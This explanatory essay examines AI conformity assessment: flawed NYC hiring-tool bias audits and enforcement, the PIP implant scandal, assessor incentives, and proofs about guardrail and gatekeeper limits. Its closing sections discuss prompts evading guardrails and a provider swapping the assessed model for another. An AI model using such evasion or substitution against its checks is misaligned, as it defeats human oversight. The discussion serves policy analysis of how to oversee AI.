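Some audits hardly tested the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data if there is too little data from real applicants, and about 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. Some auditors invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator. Random scores will usually show little difference between large groups, however biased the real tool is.

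Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool. The result may have little relevance to an employer that sets a much higher cut-off score than the others.

### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

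The department mostly waited for complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. One caller received advice to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so may benefit from stricter enforcement.)

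The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, since a department that receives few complaints and overlooks most potential violations would have little evidence either way. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

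Enforcement may be improving. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert, the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The warning is about the department's work in general, so hiring tools may not get more attention.

For most Annex III systems, the EU will also depend on authorities that look for problems after release. They have stronger powers than New York's department, including access to the technical file and test data. But an authority with too few experts could make the same mistake of checking that a document exists without noticing what is wrong with it.

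### The breast implants that passed

European medical devices have gone through conformity assessment for decades, so their record is longer than AI's. In the best-known failure, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained the CE marking for breast implants filled with medical silicone and then secretly used industrial silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP's implants before they came off the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court convicted PIP's founder and several former managers of fraud.

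The implants belonged to Class III, the highest-risk class of devices, and PIP had appointed an outside company, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, as its notified body to audit its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory several times, always by appointment, but did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. A court in Frankenthal dismissed her claim in 2013 and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what notified bodies had to do.

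The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The judgment also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines whether patients can claim compensation from them.

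Under the first part of the judgment, a notified body must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but it may never get that evidence if it does not examine the devices or the invoices. The second part left patients with different prospects in different countries. Palmer and Campbell (2017) point out in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* that the court returned the question of direct liability to national judges, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) asked whether the judgment had increased uncertainty. In France, an appeal court ruled for TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris court of appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

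The PIP case "heavily influenced" the revision of EU device law, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). The new Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. The AI Act's Annex VII requires periodic audits and allows further tests but does not mention unannounced visits.

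Stricter checks also need more assessors. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for moving older medical devices to the new rules, partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to assess them in time. Many of the same bodies will also have to assess whether medical AI complies with the AI Act.

One scandal is not enough to estimate how often conformity assessment fails. Notified bodies may have kept many dangerous devices off the market during the same years without attracting news coverage. PIP also committed fraud, which is harder to detect than an honest mistake. But an AI provider could commit a similar fraud more easily, by having one model assessed and supplying another. A notified body that reads only the technical file would not notice.

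### Can a company choose a test that it will pass?

A provider that sets its own criteria can make them easy to meet. New York's law sets no pass mark, but employers could still influence the outcome by deciding whether the law applied to them, which data the auditor received and, in practice, whether to publish the result. A strict threshold would not have prevented employers from making these choices.

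A company's own criterion can still be useful. The company's engineers may know better than a regulator which errors matter, and once they have written down a limit, managers will find it harder to ignore a bad result. This works best if an outsider can check that the limit was set before the test. Authorities can do this under the AI Act, but under the voluntary frameworks a customer would have to ask the company.

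The AI Act also deals better with claims that a system is exempt. An employer in New York can decide, without telling anyone, that the law does not cover its tool, while a provider that relies on the exemption in Article 6(3) must register the system in the EU database. Researchers will at least be able to count these claims. But a provider that decides its product is not on the Annex III list does not have to register it, so null compliance could also occur in the EU.

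### Does it matter who pays the assessor?

PIP chose and paid its notified body, and employers in New York choose and pay their auditors. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown. They found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Clients whose tools failed could have kept those audits private, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient.

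Assessors also have reasons to be strict. A notified body can lose its designation, and certificates have little value if the certifier is known for approving anything. The AI Act's rules on independence and on sharing information about refusals also make it harder for a provider to look for a more lenient assessor. But the provider still pays the fee and usually chooses the assessor.

Wright and colleagues cite research showing that companies and outside auditors reported false data on air pollution. In one of the cited studies, Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in factories in India. For some of the factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck their measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The effect might be smaller for AI, because unfairness is harder to measure than pollution.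 But the experiment is good evidence that an assessor's incentives can change the safety of the thing assessed. Neither ISO certification nor the AI Act's normal procedure for notified bodies uses the arrangement it tested.

### Does paperwork displace testing?

Writing documents takes time that engineers could spend on tests, and a complete file can give managers and authorities false confidence. In an extreme example, the New York audits based on random numbers contained the required tables but no information about how the tool treated real people.

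TÜV Rheinland's role was to audit PIP's quality system, and its audits did not reveal which silicone was in the implants. A laboratory test might have revealed this, but if Schmitt was right, the invoices would have too. Reviewing more paperwork could therefore have helped, provided the assessor compared the documents PIP wrote for the audit with documents it had not written for that purpose.

An assessor of the essay tool could do something similar. Even if the technical file contained an excellent report on 1,600 essays by recent learners of the language, the assessor could ask for the automatic logs from a school trial and check whether the software version matches the one in the report and how often teachers changed the tool's marks. This might take an afternoon and would be more informative than another policy document.

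### What the NIST proof shows about one-time approval

An approval applies to a system at one point in time, but systems, users and attackers change. Even an annual check may lapse. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 and could match only 13 with a report from 2024, although some employers may have stopped using the audited tools.

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that it presented as support for moving from "one and done" security to continuous monitoring and updates. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the controls that are supposed to block forbidden requests to an AI system. The proof adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It works roughly as follows:

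1. Choose a large number *n*. There are only finitely many computer programs of up to *n* bits, and each prints at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words. Some forbidden prompts are therefore too complex for any program of up to *n* bits to print.
2. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print that prompt.
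3. The search program would be short. It needs a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, which is only 20 bits if *n* is a million.
4. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find such a proof.

Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any set of guardrails, but the steps above show only that a checker cannot prove certain facts about the length of programs. A guardrail can block a prompt without proving those facts. A chatbot that refused every request would let no forbidden prompt through, though it would be useless. The conclusion may well be true of any useful chatbot, but the best evidence for it is that attackers keep finding new ways past guardrails.

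Vassilev's definition of guardrails includes both approval workflows and monitoring, so any limit the proof establishes applies to both. The proof contains no failure rates and does not compare the two. It also does not address ordinary errors that occur without an attacker, such as a tool marking recent learners too harshly.

NIST's practical advice, which does not depend on the proof, is that organisations should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. An approval gate can support this if the approver also examines the plan for monitoring and updates, and can withdraw approval when monitoring reveals a problem.

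### Can a gatekeeper ever be sure?

A second proof deals with approval more directly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper may use only evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows what such evidence can establish for three simple rules.

| Rule | Can it confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
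|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program breaks the first rule, anyone who watches for long enough will see the violation. But a program that has followed the rule for a million steps may still break it on the next. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers above two in turn and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026.

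With a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any rule by running the program until the limit. For some programs, no method that is always correct can be much faster, so checking a year of behaviour could take about a year of computation.

These are worst cases. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and found that the problem comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper rather than from typical ones. The theorem gives no probability that a real AI system will cause harm.

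It also leaves the gatekeeper a safe option, which is to approve only programs that come with a proof and refuse the rest. For example, a program whose code contains no forbidden action is easy to approve. The gatekeeper will also refuse some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows that this can be acceptable if there is a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. Developers could make approval easier by having an agent's programs written in a restricted form that a machine can check. Doing this for the language model that writes the programs is much harder, so approval of the model itself still has to rely mainly on tests.
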